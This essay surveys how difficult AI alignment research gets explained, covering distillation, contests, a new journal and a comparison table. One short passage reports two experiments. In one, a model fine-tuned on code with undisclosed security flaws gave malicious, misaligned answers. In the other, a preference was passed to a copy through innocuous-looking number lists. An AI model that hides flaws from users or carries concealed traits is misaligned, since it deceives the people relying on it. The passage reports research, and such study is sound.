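Singular learning theory was well established before alignment researchers became interested in it. Sumio Watanabe had proved its main theorems over about two decades and written textbooks on it, but not for alignment researchers. Liam Carroll explained it to them in 2023 in *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a series of posts that grew out of a master's thesis.

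Its central formula concerns a Bayesian learner that compares different regions of a network's possible weights after seeing n examples. The learner prefers the region with the lowest value of F:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the error at the best point in the region, and λ measures how complex the region is. In classical statistics λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it can be much smaller, because many settings of the weights give the same output. For example, a model that outputs w₁w₂x has two weights, but only their product matters, so λ is ½ instead of 1.

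The formula implies that the learner can switch suddenly from one region to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one region has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 2, and another has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 10. The learner stays in the first, simpler region until it has seen about 7,100 examples, then switches to the second, more accurate one. Carroll used small models to show how such switches happen, but called the theory's usefulness for alignment speculative.

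The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk, supported the series. Carroll's supervisor, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, was its chief editor. Carroll could manage without Watanabe because the theorems were already published and an expert was available to catch mistakes.

Wentworth developed the theory of natural abstractions, which holds that different minds, including AI systems, tend to arrive at the same concepts because some summaries of the world are useful to almost anyone. A gas contains countless molecules, for example, but little more than its temperature and pressure matters to anything far away. In *Call For Distillers* (2022), Wentworth admitted to having trouble explaining this work. One post came out about two months after the rough mathematics was done because a decent explanation took so long to write. Wentworth still didn't think the explanation was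 very good, and had yet to explain well why the theorem was interesting.

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner restated the main claims of Wentworth's theory and wrote formal proofs of several results. They also criticised the progress of the research, its relevance to alignment and Wentworth's methods. If Wentworth had instead hired an assistant to polish his original posts, the assistant would have found it awkward to write such criticism.

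### Experimental results

Most experiments in alignment are easier to explain than these theories. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving a user code with security flaws and not mentioning them. The trained model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions that had nothing to do with code. Later that year Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls 60% of the time, compared with 12% before.

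A reader can understand either finding from a few examples, but the reasons for it are much harder to explain. Each team set up a website to explain its work, but these websites accompany conventional papers, whereas an article on the Thread is usually the publication itself.

Anthropic's Alignment Science team modelled its blog on the Thread's informal updates and uses it for notes and early findings that may not warrant a full paper. OpenAI's alignment researchers started a similar blog in December 2025. The people who did the research usually sign the posts. The short note to colleagues, which needs no designer, is therefore the habit that has spread most clearly from interpretability.

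Some organisations also look for specialists. In *Technical Communications Specialist (Expression of Interest)*, the research non-profit FAR AI invited applications from people skilled in technical writing, graphic design and presentations. It had the equivalent of 12 full-time staff at the time. The role covered communication with other scientists and the public.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets the six bodies of theoretical work beside the two experiments.

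| Work | Can readers picture it? | Sign of readership | Help with pictures or writing | How settled is it? | Did the originators try to explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Embedded Agency* | Yes, as two characters | Audio version for a course | Demski drew the pictures | Open problem | Yes, at length |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Yes, as a vault | 197 contest entries | An outside illustrator | Open problem | Yes, at length |
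| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Partly | Videos and posts by others | No paid help known | Open problem | Yes, for researchers |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Only in small examples | 111 points for the introduction | Someone hired to explain it | New theory, still changing | Yes, but few could follow |
| Singular learning theory | Only in small examples | No figure available | Grant for Carroll's series | Theorems proved, use in alignment uncertain | Yes, in textbooks |
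| Natural abstractions | Yes, but not the theorems | A long outside review | No paid help known | New theory, disputed | Yes, but slowly |
| The two experiments | Yes, from examples | No figure available | No paid help known | Clear effects, causes less so | Yes, on their own websites |

The successes and the failures both had originators who were willing to explain their work. Appel wrote hours of posts and a set of exercises, but infra-Bayesianism still had a reputation as one of the most difficult topics in the field. Paid designers don't seem to have been essential, since Demski's drawings are as well liked as anything in the table, though a cartoon robot is much easier to produce than an interactive graph.

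A subject that readers can picture does seem to help. Unlike some figures in interpretability, though, these pictures are not evidence. The authors made up the vault to illustrate a claim about latent knowledge, so nobody can test the claim by studying a drawing of it.

How settled an idea is may affect who can explain it. Carroll could explain proven theorems without their originator's help, as other mathematicians eventually did with Thurston's geometry. Infra-Bayesianism was still changing, so its explainers needed the originators to correct them and tell them which parts were out of date.

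A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that problems are easier to explain than theories. The three theoretical works that their originators explained successfully all describe problems, while the three that needed other explainers are mathematical theories. A reader has to see why the obvious answers to a problem fail, and a good story can show that in a page, but using a theory requires learning definitions and theorems that become useful only later. Kosoy and Appel might have written something as popular as *Embedded Agency* if they had only needed to explain what was wrong with Bayesian reasoning.

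There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart. The sample is also skewed because the table includes only ideas that became well known enough for somebody to write about them, and omits any that an originator explained so badly that everyone ignored them. Votes, contest entries and use in a course also measure different kinds of success.

### Specialists or better authors

Wentworth concluded from such difficulties that the field needed more specialist explainers. In Wentworth's view, many technical alignment researchers are bad or mediocre at explaining their results, and writing a good explanation delays publication even for those who are better at it.

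*Call For Distillers* describes two jobs. An independent distiller picks published research, finds the intuitive story behind the mathematics and invents new examples. Wentworth had in mind someone like Robert Miles, but with a more technical audience. An adjunct distiller works directly with a researcher or team, as Mark Xu had done with Hubinger and Christiano. Wentworth thought the hardest step for an adjunct would be finding someone to work with, and suggested simply asking people.

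Xu's career fits the case for adjuncts, but it also shows why they may be hard to keep. Wentworth believed that Xu had taken up explaining in order to do technical research later, and Xu was already a co-author of ARC's report. A person who understands new mathematics well enough to explain it can often do research too, and usually has more to gain from research than from explaining.

Some of Wentworth's readers thought that authors should just write better. One could not understand how anybody does useful mathematics without already having examples and an intuitive story in mind, which authors could include. Another, a mathematician, worked in two branches of geometry, one where authors are expected to explain their work thoroughly and one where poor and incomplete explanations are standard. The lower standard sometimes lets people in the second branch move faster, but the mathematician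 was still sceptical about asking less of authors.

Wentworth's own experience supports both sides. Wentworth had the intuitive story and wrote it down, so an author can do it, but it took two months. If the writing filled half of that time, or about 160 hours, a specialist who needed 40 hours of Wentworth's help would have freed 120 hours for research. The field would still have had to fund the specialist's time, and Wentworth might have missed whatever the writing revealed about the idea.

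Other readers questioned whether explaining is separate from research, since people who try to explain a paper sometimes find a mistake in it. One researcher who had spent most of five months writing explanations expected to have learned more from them than any reader would. Someone who had rewritten a textbook chapter in livelier language, with full credit to its author, feared that academics would see such work as lazy or even close to plagiarism.

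A commenter proposed sitting beside a member of the intended audience, asking them to think aloud as they read a draft, and noting where they get stuck. This would help both authors and specialists, and it would address the underestimates that Hinds found among experts. It takes perhaps an hour per reader.

### Contests, courses and a journal

Two programmes and a proposal followed within months of Wentworth's call. An AI safety distillation contest for students opened in April 2022. In August, Hazell's *Another call for EA distillers* (2022) proposed a dedicated role or small team to summarise important writing for the effective altruism community, which funds much work on AI risk. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* introduced a six-week course, beginning in September, in which groups of three or four people and a facilitator would practise explaining research.

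One LessWrong reader who looked back on this wave of projects thought some of the explanations were great but many were mediocre, and had come to recoil from posts with "distillation" in the title. Writing an explanation is a good way for beginners to learn, but when many beginners publish theirs, the good ones become harder to find. The reader also pointed out that Wentworth had asked for distillers, not distillations. Contests and short courses produce one-off pieces of writing, which few people can make a career of.

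Money was part of the difficulty. Wentworth had suggested two funders to would-be distillers, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, but the FTX fund collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Wentworth also declined to offer prizes for explanations of the natural abstractions work, partly because of the administration involved, and reasoned that other people were well qualified to pay for such explanations because they were the audience. The prize for explaining infra-Bayesianism followed the same logic, since Wentworth was among those who wanted to understand it.

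The new Alignment Journal pays for a modest amount of explaining as part of peer review. *An Alignment Journal* (Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to publish each accepted paper with a "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs beside the authors' own. A reviewer summarises the paper, describes its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and advises who should read it. The paper's authors don't have to agree with the reviewer abstract, but they may withdraw the paper if they can't get a passage changed.

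The organisers first tried this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. Reviewers were to receive $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for writing the abstract. Reviewing a paper cost about $850 in all. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the abstract's wording, but there was very little conflict. For the journal, they proposed raising the abstract payment to $300.

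Like Distill's editors, the reviewer has two roles, but they conflict less here because the reviewer only adds a short explanation after deciding that the paper is good enough, and doesn't improve the authors' own. The reviewer is also paid for the work. A few paragraphs can't teach a theory, though. In 2020, a reviewer abstract could have warned readers that infra-Bayesianism required functional analysis, but they would still have needed something like Gelb's series.

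The Alignment Journal may accept such a series. Its criteria don't require a paper to be strictly new, and the editors welcome insightful synthesis and "translational" work. They will reject surveys without deep synthesis. They will also reject interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish, which would probably exclude many articles on the Thread. The senior editors include Kosoy and Murfet, who have both seen how much work it takes to make a difficult theory readable. As of 2026, the editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October.
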